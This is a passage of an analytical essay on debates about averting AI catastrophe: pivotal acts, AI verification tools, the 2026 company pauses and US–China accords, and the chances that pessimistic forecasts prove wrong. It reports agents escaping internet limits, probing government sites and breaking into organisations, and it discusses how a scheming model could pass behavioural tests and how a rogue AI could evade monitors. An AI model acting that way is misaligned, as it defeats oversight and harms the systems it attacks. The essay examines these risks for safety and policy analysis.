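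Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices stands ready to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. The devices would use non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses. If one institution imposed all this on the world, that would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, some companies and states might design the devices while others built and installed them in different countries. Critch argues that this would be safer and more practical than leaving everything to one laboratory, but he doesn't predict that humanity will manage this much coordination.

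Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He called the operator a global dictatorship and asked whether it would use AI drones to kill leaders who resisted. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Critch's plan sounds milder because he leaves the enforcement vague, so nobody can tell whether it is milder until he describes it.

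He is right that Critch leaves out the hardest part. But calling the plan a dictatorship assumes that a single authority would run the whole system. Governments could run the devices on their own territory, as they run their own police. The difficulty is that a country might refuse. The others would then have to accept the gap or apply pressure, which could range from trade restrictions to war. Critch's plan is less frightening than Yudkowsky's only if milder pressure is enough, and Critch gives no reason to expect that.

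Detecting rogue AI is another problem. An engineer in the discussion sketched a system in which many computers would inspect internet traffic and send alerts, in a fixed format, to a central machine with no outside connection. A person would review each alert before anyone acted on it. The design would make the central machine hard to hack, but a rogue AI might escape notice by not looking suspicious. Another participant pointed out that the detectors would need frequent updates to recognise new kinds of AI, and that each update would give an attacker another way in.

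False alarms would cause trouble even without an attacker. Suppose the system checks ten million computers, ten of which are running a rogue AI. It recognises all ten but also wrongly suspects one harmless computer in a thousand. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms along with the ten real ones. A safe AI could help people sort through them, but it couldn't settle whether one country is allowed to destroy a computer in another.

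A defender of pivotal acts objected more broadly that adding institutions and procedures may make a careful project less likely to cause a disaster itself without necessarily making a disaster less likely overall. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held back tests, which prevented some harm from faulty ones, but the lack of testing did much more harm. A careful AI project that has to consult everyone could similarly lose the race to a careless one.

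Someone else replied that looking for pivotal acts makes people overlook gradual change, such as a process that persuades a fifth of developers each year to take safety seriously. If it persuaded a fifth of the remaining developers every year, only about a tenth would still be unpersuaded after ten years. That would be a large improvement, but Yudkowsky's argument is about the developers who would remain unpersuaded.

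### What AI could add

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed proposal for using AI in this way. It recommends building tools that help people see dangers coming and act on them together. Market demand will eventually produce many of these tools, but people could develop some of them months or even years sooner by collecting the right training data, setting aside computing power, and preparing institutions to use them. A few months might be enough for a protective tool to arrive before the danger it protects against. A group can also build such a tool without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires broad agreement.

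Its most relevant suggestion is AI that checks whether countries or companies are keeping an agreement. Two governments may both prefer a joint limit on AI training to a race, but refuse to sign because each expects the other to cheat. Human inspectors could look inside the data centres, but might leave with commercial or military secrets. An AI inspector could examine the records, report only whether the site had kept to the limit, and erase what it had seen.

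How good the inspection has to be depends on the stakes. Let q be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, L what the cheat loses if they do, and g what it gains if they don't. Keeping the agreement pays if

q × L > (1 − q) × g.

If the loss from being caught is three times the gain from cheating, inspectors have to catch more than 25% of cheats to deter cheating. If a government believes that cheating would win it the whole race, the gain might be nine times the loss, and inspectors would have to catch more than 90%. If nobody is willing to punish a cheat, even excellent inspection will not deter anyone. AI can help inspectors catch more cheats, so it helps where the obstacle is missing knowledge. The gain and the loss depend mostly on how much governments want to win and what they would do to one that cheated.

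Both sides would also have to trust the inspector. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to believe a report from the other's model unless it could examine how that model was built. Mathematical proofs about the inspection software might help, but they would not show that the records were complete.

AI forecasts might help rival governments agree on how dangerous the next generation of AI would be, if the forecasting system had a long record of success and both governments trusted it. The forecasts could also help legislators who hear contradictory claims from experts. But a system can build a record only on questions that can be settled soon, and success on those is weak evidence that it can predict a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Forecasts would also be less helpful to company leaders, several of whom already say publicly that the danger is great.

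Negotiation tools could find agreements that people would otherwise miss. Suppose one company would accept a pause of up to ten weeks, another would join only if the pause lasts at least six, and neither wants to reveal its limit. An AI mediator could learn both limits in confidence and suggest eight weeks. But if the first company would accept no more than four weeks, no agreement would be possible, and the mediator could only help them find that out sooner.

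A convincing demonstration of risk could change what people want as well as what they know, which is how Critch hopes outsiders will come to support regulation. Something like a test of this came in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at hacking. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treated the model's abilities as having made the risks undeniable. It also compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because they are so slow. But the same demonstration can make a government want the technology more, since a general who watches an AI break into a computer network may see that it is dangerous and also want to have it before anyone else does.

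Forethought warns that better coordination tools could help a small group seize power and keep it. Tools for making binding commitments could help someone extort others with credible threats, or lock in important decisions before humanity is wise enough to make them. Even so, it thinks around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

### A halt that needs no AI help

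MIRI doesn't want governments to wait for these tools, since people could set up the off switch it proposes without help from AI. The tools might also come too late, because an AI good enough to bring rival powers to an agreement might not arrive long before a dangerous AI does.

A complete halt is also easier to check than a slowdown. Data centres that train leading models are large and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors can find them and confirm that they have stopped. If the rule allows safety research but not work on stronger models, inspectors have to know what people are doing inside, since both kinds of work may use the same chips. AI inspectors would therefore be most useful for enforcing a partial slowdown. The complete halt MIRI proposes requires inspectors to know less, but it requires far more political will because companies would have to stop the work entirely.

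Governments already have some of the means to halt dangerous AI development. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese organisations rent remotely. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the most advanced chip China could buy, even with a licence, was Nvidia's second-tier H200. The United States can therefore restrict access to advanced chips beyond its borders without help from a superhuman AI, but it is using that ability to stay ahead of China and has not applied the same limits to its own companies.

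This supports MIRI's claim that governments could do much more with the knowledge they have, though it doesn't make a halt politically likely. One sceptic told Critch to first seek a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Such a ban ought to be far easier to achieve than a worldwide system for shutting down computers.

### Companies that slowed down in 2026

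Amodei once said that a pause was impossible because rival countries would not join and investors with trillions of dollars would oppose it. By the end of July 2026, he and other employees of leading AI companies, more than 1,100 people in all, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms, including that the signatories were naive about China and were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves.

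AI companies did stop some dangerous development. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, but in either case OpenAI was reacting to its agents' behaviour. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to press reports, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests.

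Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes in early September were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators whatever others did. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). Endorsing a slower pace required very little of the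 companies, however, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) points out that acting on it would be harder.

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be almost half of a three-month lead.

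UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers had already moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Smaller experiments continued, so progress on capability didn't stop.

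Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in a prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The post accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. But that is much weaker evidence than a rival would want before slowing down too.

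An AI inspector might supply such proof by reading Anthropic's internal records and reporting only whether the training had begun. This is partly a technical problem, because someone would have to show that the inspector was reliable and had seen all the records. But Anthropic would also have to let it in, and its rivals would have to be willing to slow down if the report was good. According to a proposal described by Fudan University, a lone pause would achieve much less than one that well-resourced laboratories in several countries began together, under conditions that everyone could verify.

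Amodei now wants Congress to make some of these limits compulsory. UA.News lists his proposals, which include risk assessments before each training run, independent testing, and a regulator that could ban the release of a dangerous model. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve its successors. Anthropic has begun following a 14-day version of this rule on its own.

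A fixed wait before each new model can help build the next would limit the number of such steps in a year, however quickly AI does the research. A 90-day wait would allow at most four, and a 14-day wait at most 26. Older models could still do research during the wait, so the rule would slow self-improvement without stopping it. The rule would also need close monitoring, because someone has to decide whether an experiment is safety research, which is allowed, or work on a stronger model.

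OpenAI's leaders replied the same day with a proposal to limit how much more intelligent than humans an AI may become. Developers would raise the limit in stages as their safety methods improved, starting with proof that people can see and understand what a model is doing. The leaders suggested tracking intelligence by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Their chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories calculate this figure differently, so outsiders couldn't easily compare the results. The leaders also didn't say what should happen to a company that broke the limit, the same gap Yudkowsky found in Critch's plan.

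Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors. The company had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares eleven days before the essay appeared, so it has a financial interest in how people see it. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas this argument is happening in public. A self-interested company can still propose a good rule, but its interest is another reason to have someone else check whether the company complies.

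### What governments agreed to

On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety that nobody can enforce in court. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they set deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to hold the first meeting of an independent board committee that reviews their compliance. One purpose of the controls is to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". These are real improvements if the companies carry them out, but the accord does not limit how powerful an AI they may build or how quickly.

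The United States and China also agreed in September to talk about advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. According to the White House, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The China specialist Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely use of the channel would be to report an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

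AI could do some of this work, for example by tracing an intrusion to its source or translating technical evidence. But Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the modest September agreement. China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. Triolo adds that the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. An AI able to keep secrets might one day make that easier.

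The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed to establish basic safety limits. Bessent described a narrower understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, and said it would not affect the competition between the two countries. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that at a regional summit in the same city, Trump said people had to be careful with AI's bad elements and promised to oppose any global regulation that might control or restrain it.

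### What moved them

Most of these decisions followed harm done by unsafe agents. OpenAI paused training after its agents misbehaved, and Anthropic made its August changes after finding that its models had broken into real organisations. The controls in the White House accord target the same kind of behaviour, and the break-ins are the obvious example of what the United States and China would report to each other.

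Anthropic's November delay is a partial exception. The company says it acted before anything went wrong, though the summer's incidents probably influenced the standard it thought necessary. Its decision to hold Mythos back from February to June is a clearer exception, because the model's demonstrated abilities were enough to persuade Anthropic without an accident. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is some support for Critch's hope that people will respond to a demonstration. But Anthropic was already worried about AI, so it was much easier to persuade than a sceptical government would be.

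Safe AI mostly helped people understand harm that other AI had already done. Hugging Face and the outside investigators both relied on AI to analyse the break-in. Without that help, the public would have learned less about how the attacking agents cooperated, and might have learned it too late to affect the autumn's debate. There is no public evidence that an AI forecaster, mediator or treaty inspector contributed to any of the agreements.

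Knowledge affected what institutions were willing to do, but only to a limited extent. The companies gave up weeks of work, and the governments accepted voluntary controls and a way to warn each other. None of them stopped trying to build stronger AI. Within two months of agreeing to talk about the danger, the United States tightened its limits on China's chips again.

AI tools might help more if they were ready before the next incident. One reader of Critch's first essay compared the problem to a pandemic. A sudden shock can change officials' priorities even if it doesn't make them wiser, and someone who already has factories, supply chains and trial designs in place can then get approval much faster. Similarly, engineers could build an AI inspector now, test it with a few volunteer companies, and offer it to governments when they next want an agreement. This plan would still require a survivable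 incident that was serious enough to change governments' minds.

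## What would have to happen for the pessimistic case to be wrong

A survivable incident that changed governments' minds would be lucky, and Yudkowsky thinks humanity now needs some kind of luck. In late 2021 he said he saw no way out "through hard work alone", but that people could hope for "a miracle that violates some aspect of my background model" and try to be ready for it. By a miracle he meant a favourable surprise, which need not be wildly improbable, because his model of the world may be wrong.

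### Preparing for a surprise without assuming one

*Possible miracles*, a 2022 essay by Akash and Thomas, lists 19 developments that could make the pessimistic case wrong. Fewer than 300 people were working on alignment at the time, so a newcomer might see something they had all missed. AI might turn out to be less inclined to deceive than theorists fear, or chips might stop improving, which would leave more time. Akash, who found many of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling, worried that the word "miracle" suggests a chance below 1% and encourages people to wait and hope. The essay recommends looking for projects that would make each development more likely or help people notice it in time.

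Yudkowsky warns against acting as if one particular surprise were sure to come. Some people assume that a certain scheme will work because everyone will die if it fails. He thinks they rarely stop at one assumption, because they keep meeting unwelcome facts and assuming those away too. If a plan rests on four independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all four hold is 0.2⁴, or about 0.2%. People who follow such a plan are preparing for a situation they are almost certainly not in, and they may use up money and staff that could have helped in many others.

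Christiano agrees with him about this, writing in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that even if alignment proves easy, people who bet in advance on the reason will probably pick the wrong one. Both would rather raise the log odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and each doubling of the odds counts as one unit of progress. A doubling raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 1% chance only to about 2%. Both gains count equally on this scale, so someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless can still see a point in small improvements.

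Yudkowsky called this attitude dying with dignity. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts his bleak outlook and his goal for the sake of argument, but calls the phrase demotivating. In card games, an "out" is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one, and a player can play so that they win if it comes. Planning around a single out is close to the mistake Yudkowsky warns about, but planning around several makes more sense. For example, better tools for seeing what a neural network has learned would be useful after many of the 19 surprises.

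One reader of the essay objected that nobody understands the future of AI well enough to call any departure from expectations a miracle. Christiano expects some of the things that would surprise Yudkowsky.

### A task that takes labour but little power

The claim that there are no pivotal weak acts would be wrong if even one job needed enormous labour, stayed harmless when a million copies of an AI worked on it, and ended the period of risk. The first sign would probably be a detailed public proposal in which Yudkowsky's side had tried hard to find a fatal flaw and failed.

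No proposal had reached that point by late 2026. Repairing the world's software takes a lot of labour, and an AI that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Secure software also doesn't stop a developer who owns a data centre. Tracking chips is less dangerous, but it achieves nothing unless governments act on the records.

Few people argue that such a task exists. Optimists more commonly think that nobody needs one. *Success without dignity* argues that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research fields and communities concerned with the danger hardly grow in size or influence. On that view, ordinary competence and some luck might be enough, without any single task making the difference. Christiano similarly hopes that smaller contributions add up.

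### Progress that stops at a useful level

The pessimistic argument assumes that AI will keep improving. If it stopped improving when it could do serious research but could not yet overpower humanity, people would have time to use it. Akash and Thomas suggest several reasons this might happen, including a shortage of computing power and the possibility that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, never leads to AGI. Developers would then spend several times as much on each new model and see little improvement. The same result at every leading company for two or three years would be good evidence that progress had stalled, though a single disappointing model would be weak evidence.

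The evidence in late 2026 suggests that AI progress isn't slowing, since METR found it speeding up at Anthropic. Christiano doesn't expect progress to halt at a convenient level either. He thinks there are probably no strong technical hurdles near human ability, and that AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years.

In Go, AI stayed near human level only briefly. Rob Bensinger of MIRI makes this point in a comment on *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, by Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2022). Only about a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional player and the last time a professional beat the best AI. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, needed about 72 hours of play against itself to surpass what humans had learned in 2,500 years. Bensinger calls this a strong hint about science, but not proof.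 Go has fixed rules and a program can play practice games quickly, whereas a scientist often has to wait for an experiment.

Kosoy's view makes a pause in AI progress more plausible. If she is right that today's AI lacks several important features of human thinking, progress could slow while researchers look for the next one. But the pause would have to come after AI became capable enough to help much and before it could take over. People would also have to contain that AI, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that companies already struggle to contain the systems of 2026.

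### Good behaviour that lasts

Yudkowsky expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour. An AI with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, so training corrects the beliefs. But many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and nothing in training corrects the ones that would lead to disaster in other situations. He uses human evolution as an example, since it selected people for leaving descendants, yet they invented contraception once they were clever enough.

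Christiano thinks training an AI is more like animal breeding than evolution, because developers can shape an AI deliberately. If careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness, he thinks people would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human ability, and possibly far beyond it. He also sees no reason for a sudden leap from weak systems to strong ones, since developers can keep training an AI as it becomes more capable.

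Akash and Thomas include a related possibility from Christiano. An AI that roughly wants to do what people intend might help them correct its remaining faults, so an AI with slightly wrong goals would get better instead of worse. If this is true for a wide range of starting points, developers don't need to be very accurate in setting the AI's initial goals.

A later commenter on their essay claimed that something like this had already happened, because models trained on plenty of data about human values had generalized those values further than their abilities. Yudkowsky predicts the reverse. The claim is hard to accept as a general rule, since very capable models such as Mythos 5 attacked real targets in 2026.

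Another hope in the essay was that language models would keep imitating many kinds of writer without pursuing goals of their own, even after they became superhuman. This looks less likely than it did in 2022, because developers now train models to complete long tasks.

Stronger evidence for lasting good behaviour would be a steady fall in misconduct from one generation to the next, in situations that nobody had trained the models for. Even that would leave a difficulty, because a scheming AI would also behave well while it waited. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model is sound and that it is scheming, and expects either kind to pass every behavioural test. After a thousand passes, the chance that it is scheming is still 50%. An examination of the model's inner workings could do more. If it caught 80% of schemers and wrongly accused 10% of sound models, a clean result would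 lower the chance to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

Nobody has an examination with known error rates like these. Akash and Thomas suggest networks may become easier to read as they approach human level, because they will use more human concepts, but Yudkowsky expects an AI's thoughts to be utterly alien. He adds that people who found out that a medium-strength AI was planning to kill people still wouldn't know how to build a stronger one that wasn't.

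### A safety theory that people can check

Yudkowsky thinks alignment probably has simple solutions. He says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could perhaps build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of a simple idea that took a long time to find is a change to neural networks. For decades, most networks passed signals through a complicated S-shaped function that worked badly when there were many layers. Researchers eventually replaced it with a function that works much better and that a schoolchild can understand. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

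If a safe AI found a valuable idea for alignment, and people could confirm that it was right, the AI would not need to be strong or trustworthy. Yudkowsky denies that people could confirm anything so valuable. He argues that a plan to save the world would rely on facts the AI had worked out and people had not, so they couldn't foresee all its effects. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner and can't tell why cold air would come out.

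Christiano replies that in practically every field, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The air conditioner example partly supports him, because someone in the thirteenth century who managed to build one could feel the cold air. People can check an AI's idea in the same way if a failed trial does no lasting harm. They can test a theory about how today's models learn this way, but not a claim about what a superintelligence will do once it has power, unless the theory connects the two.

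A convincing theory would have to predict which of the next generation of models would misbehave, and in what circumstances, before those models existed. Separate teams, including sceptical ones, would have to confirm the predictions, and the theory would have to keep predicting correctly for later generations without being revised.

AI's recent work in mathematics gives some reason for hope, since computers have checked many of the proofs. But no AI has produced a theory of this kind for alignment.

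Yudkowsky's pessimism also rests on his own long experience of working on alignment. MIRI tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would let people switch it off but wouldn't want to be switched off. Christiano considers this weak evidence. He says society has spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most problems established fields routinely solve.

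### More intelligent people

Yudkowsky advises humanity to "back off and augment", which means halting the development of stronger AI and making people more intelligent before they return to alignment. He doesn't think the augmented people would need to be told how to solve it, but they would have to be "past the point of expecting things to work that sometimes don't work". If he is right, human judgement is what is missing, and a narrow AI that did only biology might help people gain it while remaining passively safe.

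Rogero might support narrow AI for human enhancement if a treaty could define such AI without leaving enormous loopholes, but he doesn't think this hope justifies letting AI companies carry on. Greenblatt also thinks enhancement is worth pursuing, though he puts more hope in aligning AIs that are only slightly better than human experts.

Choosing among embryos is the most straightforward method. Thousands of genetic differences each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and researchers can add them up into a rough score. Parents who use IVF could have a laboratory score their embryos and implant the one that does best. With ten embryos, the expected gain over an average one is about

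1.54 × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2) IQ points.

The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and a standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. R² is the share of the differences between people that the score explains. The formula halves it because siblings have about half as much genetic variation as the whole population. The gain would be about 5 points if the score explained 10% of the differences and about 12 if it explained 50%.

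A gain of five points would nearly triple the share of people who score above 145, but it would rarely produce anyone more able than the best researchers alive today. Yudkowsky wants much larger gains. Laboratories might achieve them by repeating the selection over several generations, using eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Biologists have bred mice from such eggs, but they would have to show that the method is safe for humans. Editing an embryo's genes could also produce a larger change, but each edit might do unintended damage. Scientists often know that a stretch of DNA is associated with intelligence without knowing which difference in it is responsible. Narrow AI could help identify those differences and design safer editing tools.

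All these methods produce babies. Suppose the laboratory work would take ten years without AI's help, and the children would then need 25 years to grow up and train. An AI that made the laboratory work ten times as fast would shorten the programme from 35 years to 26. At a steady 10% risk of catastrophe a year, humanity's chance of lasting 26 years is 0.9²⁶, or about 6%. If a halt in AI development cut the yearly risk to 1%, the chance would be 77%. Enhancement is therefore much too slow to replace a halt, though it can help people use the time a halt gives them.

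Helping adults would be quicker. In the discussion of Kosoy's review, one commenter proposed connecting people closely to electronic devices without surgery. Sensors on the scalp would read the brain's activity, while sound, light or ultrasound influenced it. The commenter expected a small group to make measurable progress within months. Part of the evidence was a personal experiment with a 40-hertz tone, which the commenter found strongly stimulating, but feeling stimulated is far from being better at alignment research. The method also has risks, and the commenter had once brought on a seizure with flashing lights. A controlled trial in which healthy adults became lastingly better at difficult original work would be more convincing, but no method has yet passed one.

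The last of the 19 surprises is whole brain emulation, in which scientists copy researchers' brains into computers. Copies running a thousand times faster than normal would do a year of thinking in about nine hours. Akash and Thomas warn that the copies might seize power themselves or accidentally build a dangerous AGI.

The technology is also far away. In 2024 scientists completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. If the number of neurons scientists could map doubled every year, they would reach the human brain in about 19 years, and they would still have to turn the map into a working mind.

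Critics of enhancing human intelligence ask why very intelligent people would be any safer than very intelligent machines, since they would still have human drives such as the wish for status. One answer is that humans already care about one another to some extent and would probably continue to if their brains weren't changed too drastically, whereas nobody knows whether an AI cares about people at all. This is a good argument for modest enhancement, but it weakens as the changes become more radical.

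### Alternatives and requirements

A lasting international halt would also defeat the pessimistic argument, which makes six developments in all. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of happening, that they are independent, and that any one of them is enough. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

None of the six is likely, but together they would give humanity better than one chance in four. Christiano reasons this way when he says that hopes for alignment "can be disjunctive", meaning that any one of them could be enough. He thinks this is even truer of hopes than of fears, because people are certainly trying to solve alignment, whereas an AI will be trying to cause trouble only if those people have already failed at much of the job.

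Soares counts differently. He thinks several things must all go right, and groups them under three headings. The world has to offer some workable way of using AI to prevent catastrophe, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to solve alignment well enough for good people to use the AI. The organisation that builds it has to recognise a real solution under pressure and keep the technology from leaking. If each of the three had an independent 30% chance, the chance of all three would be

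0.3³ ≈ 3%.

He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He calls ruin "disjunctive" because a failure under any one heading can be enough to cause it.

Both calculations leave out common causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the problem is much easier than people fear, and that each of the six developments has a 41% chance if it is and a 1% chance if it isn't. The average is still 5%, but the developments now tend to happen together, in worlds where one would have been enough. For the three requirements, suppose there is a 25% chance that humanity will prove generally competent, and that each requirement has a 90% chance of being met if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The average is still 30%.

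| | If independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of six developments, 5% each | 26% | 15% |
| All three requirements, 30% each | 3% | 18% |

When outcomes share a common cause, having several alternatives helps less, and meeting several requirements together becomes more likely. With these invented numbers, the second estimate rises above the first. Soares accepts this point about his own list of problems. He writes that the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances, and that adding problems can't push it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

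The two ways of counting can also be combined. Most of the six developments are alternative ways of solving the technical problem, and developers would still have to use the solution. If there is a 26% chance that at least one development occurs, the overall chance is about 2% if the other two requirements have a 30% chance each, and about 17% if they have an 80% chance each. Some developments would help with more than one requirement. A halt would give researchers more time, and a cheap and reliable safety method would make it less important for every company to be careful. Soares agrees that good enough technical work might make up for bad organisation.

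One reader noticed that his list assumes an early rogue AI would win. If humanity had only a 3% chance of meeting all three requirements but a 20% chance of defeating a rogue AI after failing, its overall chance of survival would be about 22%. Bensinger replied that human intelligence is so far below what is possible that an early AGI would beat it. Christiano thinks other capable AI systems would exist by then and governments would resist strongly.

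Soares says his view would most likely be overturned if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else. He called it wishful thinking to expect a warning to bring this about, citing the American government's response to COVID-19. There were several warnings in 2026. Companies paused some of their most dangerous work for weeks at a time, which is more than his comparison would suggest, but they kept trying to build stronger AI.
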